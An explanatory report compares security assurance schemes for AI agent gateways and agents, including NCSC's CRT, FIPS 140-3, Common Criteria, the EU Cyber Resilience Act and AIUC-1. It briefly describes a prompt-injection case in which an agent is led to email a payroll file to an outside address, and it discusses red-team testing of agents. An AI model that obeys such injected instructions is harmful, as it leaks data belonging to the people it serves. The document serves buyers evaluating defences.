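Few buyers can run all of these checks themselves, so many look for an official result on the product instead. Government schemes examine security products, but each covers only particular properties, which may not include the one that matters most to a buyer. The UK's newest scheme has this problem with agent gateways. Other schemes certify AI agents, as AIUC-1 does, or a company's management system rather than security products, and they have different gaps.

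### Cyber Resilience Testing

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) created Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) to assess how well products that connect to the internet or another public network withstand attacks through those connections. Its method, Principles Based Assurance, is a form of assurance case, with claims, arguments and evidence.

In the edition of April 2025, NCSC groups 18 principles under five themes and breaks each principle into claims that a vendor can support with evidence. There are 70 claims in all:

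| Theme | Principles | Claims | One of the claims, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design and development | 4 | 19 | The software validates its input |
| Build environment security | 2 | 10 | Only authorised staff can change the build environment |
| Secure deployment and maintenance | 5 | 10 | Customers can verify the integrity of an update |
| Communication with customers | 3 | 6 | Customers get a year's notice before support ends |
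| Product-specific usage, design and operation | 4 | 25 | The product logs every security event |

NCSC says that a vendor with good evidence for every claim under a principle can claim in good faith to meet the principle. How reliable that conclusion is depends on how well the claims cover the principle. For example, one principle calls for an "effective" process for handling vulnerability reports. Its two claims are that the vendor publishes a policy and that the policy explains how to report a flaw confidentially. A vendor could satisfy both and still ignore every report. Another principle, on timely security updates, partly closes this gap.

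An assessment by an outside facility goes roughly as follows:

1. The vendor adapts NCSC's claims to its own product. According to BSI's *Inside the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)*, it may change them as long as the principle stays as strong.
2. The vendor gathers evidence that supports each claim.
3. An approved Cyber Resilience Test Facility judges whether the evidence is good enough.
4. The facility reports each gap as a risk. Duncan A, in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, describes these as risks that the product "hasn't proved it is managing". The buyer then has to manage them.

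The evidence varies widely in strength. *Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)*, from GRC Solutions, an approved facility, lists policies, old support tickets, meeting minutes, screenshots of settings, demonstrations, and tests that assessors watch "where appropriate". A screenshot shows how one machine was set up at one moment. An assessor who watches a test at least sees the product respond, though the vendor may have chosen the test.

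Some of the evidence may also come from another product. If a facility has already assessed a developer on every theme except the product-specific one, the developer only has to state that the earlier evidence applies to the new product, rather than submit it again. Up to 45 of the 70 claims can therefore rely on an earlier assessment. This is reasonable for a company that builds all its products in the same way, but a buyer should check that it does.

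NCSC also limits CRT to a "commodity" threat, which broadly means attackers using widely available tools and techniques, and concentrates it on software. A vendor that expects stronger attackers, who might target hardware the vendor has developed, has to arrange a further assessment.

### The assessment of FIOR's AI Gateway

FIOR, a UK company founded in 2025, sells an agent gateway that gives each agent a digital certificate tied to the hardware the agent runs on. Before an agent's action runs, the gateway checks it against the limits in that certificate, the company's policy, and its lists of approved models and tools, and blocks it if it falls outside any of them.

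In November 2026 FIOR announced that NCC Group, one of the approved facilities, had assessed version 26.2 of the gateway. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* explains that assessors grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. FIOR says there were 72 claims. The report lists one as in doubt and none as unmet or resting on an assumption, which leaves 71 as met.

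FIOR did not convince the assessors that people with disabilities can install, use and maintain the gateway securely. The assessors recommend testing it against the standard guidelines for accessible web content. Accessibility affects security as well as fairness, because an administrator whose screen reader skips a warning may leave a dangerous setting in place.

NCSC's April 2025 edition has 70 claims, compared with FIOR's 72. NCSC planned to publish a revised list every February, and vendors may adapt the claims, so either could explain the difference. Anyone comparing two products therefore needs to compare the claims themselves, because "no unmet claims" depends on what the claims were.

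The report is dated 9 November and FIOR released version 26.2 on 12 November, so the assessors did their work before the public release. The software may not have changed in between. A buyer can check by asking FIOR for the checksum of the build that NCC Group examined and comparing it with the installed package. The findings apply only to version 26.2, and later releases need a new assessment.

NCSC states that CRT does not assess how well a product performs its intended function, "security or otherwise", and leaves that to other services. This division makes sense for an internet-connected thermostat, because the buyer can tell whether the heating works and wants to know whether a stranger can break in. But a gateway's intended function is to stop agents from doing harm, and the scheme does not assess how well it does this, which is what most buyers would want to know.

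Suppose a customer's policy has no rule about email recipients, and an injected instruction makes an agent with a genuine certificate send the payroll file to an outside address. The gateway lets the email through and adds a signed record of it to the log. Under NCSC's 70 claims, this would not count against the gateway.

In the assurance case for an agent gateway, CRT mainly supports the sub-claim that an attacker cannot change the policy. Several of its claims concern who can log in, what administrators may do, and whether the product verifies remote commands before acting on them. This evidence matters because a gateway that an outsider could reconfigure over the internet would be useless. CRT provides much less support for the sub-claims that every tool call passes through the gateway, that the gateway applies its policy correctly, and that the policy matches what users authorised.

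One claim does come close to the gateway's function. It requires the vendor to have a test plan that covers every product requirement, and blocking forbidden actions is surely one of FIOR's requirements, so assessors could have looked for tests of it. But a test plan can cover a requirement and still omit the input that defeats it, as the two plausible tests of the Postgres server would have done.

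Facilities sometimes describe their work in ways that obscure this limit. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026), an account of an earlier assessment, describes the result as a view of "how the product performs in practice". Acubed IT's product moves data between systems with different security classifications. A customer could easily take that phrase as evidence that the product keeps secrets from reaching the wrong system, but NCSC's document does not support that reading.

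The full FIOR report is still worth reading for its details about the product. FIOR states that no information leaves the customer's organisation. But according to Biometric Update, the assessors documented outgoing connections to a control service that FIOR hosts, and did not specify what data these connections carry. The connections might only fetch updates or lists of revoked agents. A customer with strict rules about data should ask what is sent, and can record the traffic or block the connection in a trial to see what stops working.

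### Why this is not a certification

A certificate states that a product has met specified requirements, but CRT sets no minimum level for a product to meet. BSI and GRC Solutions both tell customers that the scheme issues no certificates, and the result is the facility's report.

NCSC's own material has been less consistent. In 2022, Duncan A wrote that NCSC would issue a certificate confirming that a facility had validated the evidence and the statement of risk by the proper process. An undated NCSC leaflet, *Principles Based Assurance for Technology Assurance*, promises vendors an "Assessment Certificate" confirming that an approved facility carried out an assessment. If such certificates exist, they confirm that an assessment took place, but the findings are in the report.

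Products that complete an assessment may carry the label "NCSC CRTF – Cyber Resilience Assessed". No product can fail the assessment, so one with thirty unmet claims could apparently carry the same label as FIOR's gateway. The label is useful mainly as a reason to ask for the assessment report.

NCSC chose this design because, as BSI explains, a certificate might lead buyers to ignore their own circumstances. A transport company may care most about keeping a system running, while a school may care more about keeping records confidential, and one threshold cannot suit both. The design requires buyers to read and understand a report, and vendors have an incentive to make the result sound like a pass. Becrypt (2026) announced that its operating system had been "successfully evaluated", but products cannot fail under this scheme, so the phrase means only that the evaluation finished.

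The facilities also advise the vendors whose claims they judge, and these two roles can conflict. NCSC tells vendors that a facility's experts will guide them, work with them on their claims and produce documents that help explain the risks to customers. That probably improves the claims, but a facility may then judge claims it helped to write, for a client that is paying it. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids product certifiers to provide consultancy to their clients for this reason. According to NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)*, whether a self-assessment is enough depends on how much confidence the buyer needs, so a buyer should find out which kind of assessment took place.

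### FIPS 140-3: algorithms and modules

One of CRT's claims is that a product with encryption uses a recognised cryptographic standard. A vendor can satisfy it by choosing a good algorithm, even if the code that runs the algorithm handles keys insecurely. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, goes further. A module is the part of a product, such as a chip or a software library, that does the cryptography within a defined boundary.

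NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme together. It has two stages, which vendors' brochures often mix up.

**Algorithm validation** tests whether an implementation calculates correctly. A NIST server supplies inputs, the implementation returns its outputs, and the server checks them. Testing with Wycheproof's vectors is similar, but algorithm validation focuses more on correct calculation than on resistance to known attacks. The validation covers a named version of the implementation in listed environments.

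Correct calculation is not enough to keep a key secret. Consider a program that signs MCP messages with ECDSA, a common signature algorithm. For a message with hash $h$ and a private key $d$, the program picks a random number $k$, derives a value $r$ from it, and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$$

where $n$ is a fixed number that belongs to the curve. The signature is the pair $(r, s)$. If the program uses the same $k$ for two different messages, both signatures contain the same $r$, and anyone who sees them can calculate

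$$k = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{s_1 - s_2} \bmod n, \qquad d = \frac{s_1 k - h_1}{r} \bmod n$$

The attacker now has the private key. But each signature is valid, so a test that checks signatures one at a time would not expose the fault.

**Module validation** covers the parts of the module around the calculation. An accredited laboratory examines how the module generates, stores and erases keys, where its random numbers come from, who may use which functions, and whether it tests itself when it starts. For hardware, it also examines resistance to physical tampering. The laboratory sends its report to the joint programme, which reviews it and issues the certificate. There are four security levels, and software that runs on an ordinary computer cannot get above Level 2.

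The certificate lists the module, its version and the environments in which the laboratory tested it, usually a combination of operating system and processor. A vendor may state that a software module also works elsewhere, but the programme makes no claim about how it behaves there. Many certificates also apply only when the module runs in its approved mode. A single setting could make a gateway run its validated module in another mode, which such a certificate would not cover.

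"FIPS compliant", unlike "FIPS validated", has no set definition. A vendor may mean that its product uses NIST-approved algorithms, that it contains another party's validated module, or that the vendor hopes to submit its own module for validation. Anyone can check a claim of validation against NIST's published list of certificates. The difference matters legally in the US. NIST regards encryption by an unvalidated module as no protection, so federal agencies must treat the data as plaintext.

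Validation normally lasts five years. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining certificates under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list. Agencies can keep using those modules in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not buy them for new ones. Buyers should therefore check the certificate status of any product still advertised as "FIPS 140-2 validated".

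When somebody finds a flaw in a certified version, the customer can install the patch and run code that the certificate does not cover, or keep the certified version and its known vulnerability. The programme has faster routes for small changes and security fixes, which shorten the wait for the certificate to cover the patched version but do not remove it. CRT has the same problem, since a customer who installs a patched successor to version 26.2 of FIOR's gateway is no longer running the version that was assessed.

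Even a current certificate is narrow evidence for an agent gateway, because correct signatures do not prevent prompt injection.

### Common Criteria: the security target

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) can cover a whole product and the security functions it is supposed to perform. It is therefore closer than CRT or FIPS 140-3 to what a gateway buyer needs, provided the developer chooses to include the right functions.

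The developer writes a document called the security target. It sets out what evaluators will examine, the threats the product should counter, the assumptions about its surroundings, the functions that counter the threats, and how thorough the evaluation should be. An approved laboratory first checks that the security target makes sense, and then evaluates the product against it. A national certification body reviews the work and issues the certificate.

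Governments and industry groups have written protection profiles for some types of product. These are standard sets of threats and requirements that security targets can adopt. They make products easier to compare and prevent a developer from leaving out an inconvenient threat.

A security target for an agent gateway might include this threat: "An agent under an attacker's influence sends a tool call that the policy forbids." The matching security function would be to refuse the call. The target might also include the assumptions that all tool calls pass through the gateway and that administrators write suitable policies. In the notation of the assurance case, the evaluation would cover the part of $E \subseteq P$ that depends on the gateway applying its policy. The rest of $E \subseteq P$ and all of $P \subseteq A$ would rest on the assumptions, and the laboratory would not check whether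 these hold in a customer's deployment.

An Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, usually indicates how thorough an evaluation was. At EAL1, evaluators test the functions and search public sources for known weaknesses. At EAL4, they also see the detailed design and a sample of the source code. EAL7 requires a formally verified design, but not a machine-checked proof that extends to the source code, like the one seL4's developers produced.

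A higher level therefore means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product has more functions. If one gateway has an EAL4 certificate covering its administrator login and logs, and another has an EAL2 certificate covering the blocking of forbidden tool calls, someone worried about what agents might do learns more from the EAL2 certificate.

However, evaluators also try to break into the product, and at higher levels they must act as a more capable attacker, from "basic" at EAL2 to "high" at EAL6 and EAL7. A product that reaches EAL6 has therefore survived stronger attacks than EAL2 requires. But the evaluators attack only within the boundary and assumptions of the security target.

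Windows 2000 shows how much those assumptions matter. In October 2002 it received an EAL4 certificate, with an addition for handling flaws. Its security target followed a protection profile from the US National Security Agency, which assumed a well-managed, non-hostile community of users who needed protection against casual or accidental attempts to get in. Less than a year later, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. This did not make the certificate false, because the evaluation had assumed a much friendlier environment than the one most computers were in.

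Certification schemes differ in how they use assurance levels. The US scheme evaluates products only against approved protection profiles and no longer lets vendors choose a level. The EU scheme, EUCC, issues certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on the strength of the attacks used in the evaluation. These certificates are normally valid for up to five years.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

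CRT, FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria are voluntary unless a customer demands them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, will instead make security a condition for selling most hardware and software with a network connection in the EU. The regulation as adopted applies in stages:

- **10 December 2024:** It entered into force.
- **11 June 2026:** The rules for notified bodies, the organisations that carry out independent assessments, began to apply.
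- **11 September 2026:** Manufacturers had to start reporting severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.
- **11 December 2027:** The remaining duties apply, including the CE mark.

A CE mark on equipment sold in 2026 may refer only to other EU laws, such as those on electrical safety or radio equipment.

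#### What the CE mark declares

The manufacturer, not a public authority, puts the CE mark on the product. For software, it can go on the manufacturer's website or on the EU declaration of conformity, the document in which the manufacturer takes legal responsibility. Under the Act, the manufacturer will use the mark to declare that the product and the manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities meet the essential requirements.

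These include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, security updates, a component list and a policy for receiving reports of flaws. The manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

Most of this overlaps with CRT, and none of it mentions prompt injection. But the product must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Taken literally, this could bar nearly every prompt injection filter from sale, because their makers know attackers can get past them. Regulators will probably be more lenient, since the requirements apply in light of the manufacturer's risk assessment. Until they are, a vendor would be wise to say that such a filter reduces attacks, not that it blocks them all.

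#### When the manufacturer can assess itself

The route depends on what the product mainly does:

| Category | Examples | Who can assess the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, identity management systems, software that issues digital certificates | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards or a suitable EU certification scheme; otherwise a notified body |
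| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion prevention systems | A notified body, or a certifier under a suitable EU scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A certifier, if the Commission requires it; otherwise as for class II |

An agent gateway does not clearly belong to any of these categories. FIOR's product manages identities and issues certificates, which suggests class I, but it also blocks unwanted traffic, much like a class II firewall. Its class depends on its core function. A vendor that advertises its gateway as "a firewall for agents" may find it harder to argue later that it can assess the product itself.

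A CE mark alone does not show who assessed the product. The declaration of conformity names any notified body involved, so that is the document to request.

#### Open-source code and its stewards

The Act does not apply to free and open-source software that nobody supplies in the course of a commercial activity. A researcher who publishes a prompt injection defence and earns nothing from it has no duties under the Act, and neither does a volunteer who contributes a patch to someone else's project.

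Free software can still count as commercial if its supplier charges more for support than the support costs to provide, or uses the software to sell other services. The MCP reference servers could reasonably be classified either way, because Anthropic published them at no charge as examples, but they also made its paid models more useful. The answer may differ between the archived servers and an SDK that developers install to build products.

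The Act has a category between volunteer and manufacturer, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, often a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The foundation that hosts MCP might qualify. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. It cannot be fined under the Act. It may not put a CE mark on the software, so the absence of a mark on a foundation's code does not indicate poor security.

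Manufacturers of open-source products in either of the "important" classes can still assess those products themselves, as long as they publish the technical documentation.

The Act partly settles the dispute over who is responsible for copied reference code. A company that builds the old Postgres server into an assistant it sells in the EU must take proper care in choosing that component, report any flaw it finds to the maintainers, and handle the vulnerability in its own product. A notice in the original repository that the code is only an example does not relieve the company of these duties.

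#### Unfinished software

The Act lets developers supply alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates for testing before the software meets every requirement. They may do so only for as long as testing requires, and a visible sign must make clear that the software does not comply with the Act and will not be available for any purpose other than testing.

The labels on most AI security code would not meet these conditions. "Beta" contains no statement about compliance. "Not for production use" is a warning, but it sets no limit on how long the software stays available. If a company sells a gateway as a "preview" for three years and customers rely on it every day, that would be hard to describe as a test. Non-commercial code outside the Act does not need the sign, though users would still learn more from the sign's wording than from "beta".

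### The results side by side

A buyer comparing these results needs to know what the examiner looked at and when the result stops applying:

| Result | Object examined | Criteria | Examiner | Validity | What the result does not say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT assessment | One version of a product and its developer's practices | NCSC's claims, adapted to the product | An approved facility, or the vendor in a self-assessment | That version only | Whether a gateway stops harmful agent actions |
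| FIPS algorithm validation | One implementation of an algorithm | The algorithm's specification | NIST's testing programme | The listed version and environments | Whether the product protects its keys |
| FIPS 140-3 module validation | One version of a cryptographic module | FIPS 140-3 at a stated level | An accredited laboratory, then the US and Canadian programme | Normally five years, in the tested environments | Whether the rest of the product is secure |
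| Common Criteria certificate | One version of a product, within a stated boundary | Its security target | An approved laboratory, then a national certification body | That version; normally up to five years under EUCC | Whether the target's assumptions hold for the customer |
| CE mark under the Cyber Resilience Act | A product and its manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities | The Act's essential requirements | The manufacturer, or an independent body for some products | While the product continues to conform; required from December 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company tested it |

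## Certificates for AI agents, and who issues them

CRT does not assess whether a gateway stops harmful actions, which left a gap in FIOR's otherwise favourable report. AIUC-1, a private certification scheme launched in 2025, does test for harmful actions. It covers a particular agent as its vendor runs it, including the model, prompts and tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup that wrote the scheme, also sells insurance for AI agents, and critics doubt that one company should do both.

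### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The vendor of an agent starts the process and pays for it. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, says it usually takes four to eight weeks after the scope is settled. The steps are as follows:

1. The vendor chooses an agent and defines the scope. Companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest.
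2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, documentation and safeguards with the standard and looks for gaps.
3. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps, which can include changes to policies and technical controls.
4. AIUC attacks the agent. It tests for prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, among other failures.
5. An outside auditor examines the evidence. According to the accounting firm Sensiba (2026), this includes production code, configuration and logs.
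6. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.
7. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns after a year.

The standard has more than 50 controls in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Two of the requirements concern tool calls. As CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* paraphrases them, the first requires the vendor to have safeguards that prevent the agent from taking unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond its intended scope. The second requires the vendor to have outside experts test for these failures at least every three months.

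AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, shows how the controls would apply to an agent that can issue refunds:

| Control | Evidence for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that show which tools the agent may use and how the system validates its calls |
| D003.2 | Limits on the rate or value of transactions |
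| D003.3 | Records of tool calls |
| D003.4 (supplemental) | A person's approval for sensitive actions |
| D004.1 | A test in which an assessor tries to make the agent act without authority, reach restricted data or exceed its scope |

The details of each control matter. For example, if each refund is capped at $100 but the number of refunds is not limited, an attacker could collect $49,500 in 500 refunds of $99. A buyer should therefore ask which kinds of limit the auditor found.

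D004.1 provides evidence that CRT lacks, because it tests the top claim in the gateway's assurance case, that the tools execute only calls the user authorised ($E \subseteq A$), with the real model and policy in place. As with any attack test, a good result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

Other controls rest on weaker evidence. Security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. A control that an auditor checked only by reading a policy document can therefore count as met, just like one that AIUC tested by attacking the agent.

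### What the certificates cover

KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first Big Four accounting firm to receive AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent platform KPMG developed. It does not cover the firm's other agents or the quality of its audits.

KPMG reports more than 900 technical tests on the platform, including some for hallucinations, harmful content, prompt injection and conversations about high-risk subjects. If a quarter of 900 tests were independent prompt injection attacks and all of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 1.3%. Schellman (2026) describes the certification as involving "thousands of adversarial scenarios", so either the number varies between products or the companies count tests differently. A buyer would learn more from the number of distinct prompt injection attacks than from either total.

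Vendors sometimes claim more than the certificate supports. Fieldguide (2026), whose software serves audit and advisory firms, says its certification validates that its agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work, but AIUC told the FSB that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. Schellman and AIUC both say that AIUC issues the certificate. Fieldguide says that Schellman conducted the certification, which could lead readers to think Schellman issued it.

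### The dispute over AIUC's roles

Zeltser raises three objections. The first is that the vendor decides what to certify. He writes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. For example, a company might sell a support agent that answers questions and a billing agent that can change customers' accounts. It could certify only the support agent and still put the AIUC-1 name on the front page of its website. AIUC has since proposed a definition of "AI agent" to the FSB, but a definition in the standard would not prevent this, because both products are agents. Buyers can protect themselves by reading the certificate's scope.

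The second objection is that the vendor also chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and a firm known for being strict may lose clients to one that promises a quick and easy audit. Zeltser says the same pressure has already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older kind of report on companies' security controls.

Zeltser considers the third objection the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating, where companies paid the agencies that rated them. This contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

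AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if the agents it certified caused insured losses. The rating agencies, by contrast, earned their fees without having to cover losses on the bonds they rated. An insurer also learns from claims which failures happen in practice, and could use this to improve the tests.

How strong the incentive is depends on the amounts. Let $F$ be AIUC's yearly income from certifying and insuring one agent, $p$ the chance of an insured loss in that year, and $L$ the amount AIUC would have to pay. Ignoring other costs, certifying the agent is profitable if

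$$F > pL$$

If $F$ is $60,000 and $L$ is $1 million (both invented figures), AIUC breaks even at a 6% chance of a loss. It would lose money on an agent with a 10% chance, as the founders argue, but profit from one with a 4% chance, which a hospital might consider far too dangerous. If another insurer covered 80% of each loss and AIUC's income stayed the same, the break-even point would rise to 30%. For a vendor that gets certified but doesn't buy the insurance, $L$ is zero and AIUC risks only its reputation.

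An insurer that discovers a risky agent can protect itself without changing the certificate, by raising the premium, lowering the maximum payout or excluding some kinds of loss. The buyer would then not learn of the risk. Harm that nobody claims for, such as a leak the customer never notices, also costs the insurer nothing. The founders' argument therefore shows that AIUC has a reason to avoid certifying agents that are likely to cause large insured losses, which is a lower standard than many buyers need.

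The conflict of interest that critics point to is a reason to expect lenient certificates, but it does not show that AIUC has issued any. Better evidence would be the share of applicants that AIUC refuses, and the rate of incidents among certified agents compared with similar uncertified ones. Neither side's argument, as Zeltser presents it, uses such figures. He advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents.

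The process Schellman describes creates a more immediate conflict, because AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps and then tests the result. If its staff overlook an attack when they advise on a safeguard, they may overlook it again when they design the test, just as developers tend to test for the inputs they thought of while writing the code. A certifier bound by ISO/IEC 17065's ban on consultancy could not combine these roles. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, which protects the audit but not AIUC's attack tests.

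In its submission to the FSB, AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and advises against relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods, since their mistakes would be correlated. The warning applies to AIUC's own scheme because AIUC runs the technical tests for every certificate. If those tests miss a problem, every certified agent could have it.

### What the AICPA partnership changed

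*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on 19 October 2026 that AIUC had partnered with the AICPA, the institute of American certified public accountants. Their offering pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, which follows the AICPA's criteria. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

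Zeltser, who does not mention the partnership, describes SOC 2 and AIUC-1 as separate frameworks that coexist. They still have their own criteria and results, but a vendor can now get both through a joint offering. Zeltser also wrote that AIUC-1's status as a standard rested on AIUC's own authority, but the partnership gives it the support of an established professional body.

The arrangements he criticised seem to have changed much less. Sensiba announced its full accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor on 4 November, about two weeks after the news of the partnership. Sensiba names AIUC as the accrediting body and says AIUC conducts the technical evaluations, so AIUC still decides who may audit against its standard and still attacks the agents itself. Buyers considering the joint offering should ask whether the AICPA has any say in accreditation or testing, and whether the decision to issue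 a certificate is separate from the insurance business.

Sensiba's account does show how AIUC supervises auditors. The firm received provisional accreditation in the summer and then audited Cresta, which sells an AI platform for customer service, while AIUC observed. An accreditor that watches auditors at work can reject careless ones, which partly answers the objection that vendors will choose a lenient firm. However, Sensiba knew this audit would decide its accreditation, so later audits may be less thorough. Combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2 does not stop vendors from choosing lenient auditors, because they choose their SOC 2 auditors too.

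There are still few auditors to choose from. Besides Schellman and Sensiba, the British standards body BSI offers an audit of operational controls for AIUC-1, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

### The White House accord

Independence is also the main question about an accord released on 29 September 2026, in which several large AI companies made promises to the US government. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings.

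Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who is qualified to carry out these assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from the rules she wants. Her criticism is still sound, because an "outside auditor" could spend a year on the work or a week, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

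Desai adds that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it evaluates. AIUC meets that criterion too, since Desai's own firm describes how AIUC helps vendors before testing them. She calls the AICPA's offering with AIUC a promising step and does not apply the criterion to it.

Even a strict audit under the accord would not establish that an agent gateway or an MCP server is secure, because it would examine a company's safeguards.

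### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

Two audit results that AI vendors often publish on their websites also concern the company more than the product. One is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing its use of AI. An auditor might check that the company requires someone to approve each new agent, assesses the risks first, and reviews incidents afterwards.

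Certification bodies issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The audit firm AARC-360's *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026) announced that the firm had been accredited to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers* reports that BSI, which published ISO/IEC 42006 in the UK, warned that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that AI developers run many of them. BSI sells certification and benefits from concern about its competitors, but a developer that assesses other developers does have a conflict of interest.

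SOC 2 is a report in which a licensed, independent accountant gives an opinion on a service organisation's controls over its information systems. Strictly speaking, a company with such a report is therefore not "SOC 2 certified". A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The accountant might check, for example, that employees who leave lose their access promptly.

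The AICPA is revising the criteria behind these reports. Umesh's *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026) reported the start of the consultation in late October, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Until the AICPA adopts the new criteria, a vendor cannot truthfully claim a report under them.

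| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A particular agent or agent system | An organisation's AI management system | A service organisation's controls |
| Examiner | AIUC and an outside auditor | A certification body | A licensed accountant |
| Who oversees the examiner | AIUC accredits the auditor | An accreditation body | The accounting profession and its regulators |
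| Result | Certificate from AIUC | Certificate from the certification body | Report with an opinion |
| Attacks on the agent | Required | Not part of the certificate's subject | Not part of the report's subject |

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 can certify a protocol, because a protocol is a specification and has no staff, procedures or information systems to examine. The organisation that maintains MCP could seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate would cover how the organisation manages AI, not whether the protocol resists attacks.

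The same applies to reference code. Suppose a company with both results publishes a signature library that contains the stub `verify`, which accepts every signature. An auditor may have confirmed that the company has a code review procedure and followed it in the sampled cases. The stub can still pass code review, and the library may be outside the scope of both examinations. Once another company downloads and runs the library, the first company's controls no longer apply.

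AIUC-1 does not certify reference code either. If a certified agent uses an MCP server, the tests cover the server only as that agent uses it. The certificate provides no evidence about another vendor's system that connects the same server to a different model.

### Why certificates for agents age quickly

A new version of a hosted model can change an agent's behaviour while the code stays the same. The same can happen when:

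- an administrator adds a sentence to the system prompt;
- the maintainer of an MCP server rewrites a tool's description, which the model reads;
- a manager raises the limit above which a person must approve a payment.

A change to an agent's model, prompts, tools, permissions or approval limits could make a previously unsuccessful attack work. AIUC includes all of these in the list of "material changes" that it recommends to the FSB, along with changes to data sources, monitoring and the agent's purpose.

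A simple model shows how much difference quarterly tests make. Suppose material changes happen at random, on average $\lambda$ times a month, and are never reversed. The chance that the agent is still in its tested configuration after $t$ months is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If $T$ months pass between tests, the average share of time that the agent spends in the configuration that AIUC last tested is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

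With one change a month, an agent would spend about 8% of its time in a configuration that AIUC had tested if tests were yearly, and 32% if they were quarterly. Quarterly tests are a large improvement, but they would still leave the agent in an untested configuration about two-thirds of the time. Many changes will make no difference to an attacker, but nobody knows which ones make the agent less secure until somebody tests them.

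The quarterly tests also do not repeat the audit. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results. Fin, which sells customer service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so certificates from June and December may rest on different requirements.

Many customers change the certified configuration as soon as they deploy the agent. A bank, for example, will connect a certified agent to its own customer records and payment tools, which the vendor's tests did not include, so the bank has to test its own deployment. AIUC itself told the FSB that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

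### Proposals for continuous assurance

AIUC proposes that a material change should trigger a new assessment without waiting for the next scheduled one. The organisation would identify which risks, controls and tests the change affects, and repeat only those tests. If the refund agent gains a tool for changing delivery addresses, for example, testers would attack the new tool both alone and in combination with refunds. They would not have to repeat the tests for offensive language if the organisation could show that the change does not affect them.

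Each system would have a record listing its configuration, the version of the criteria, the tests and their dates, open findings, the changes that require reassessment, and the person responsible. The record would also show whether the system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. A buyer would learn much more from this than from a certificate with an expiry date. AIUC suggests a format that software can read but does not want the FSB to require one.

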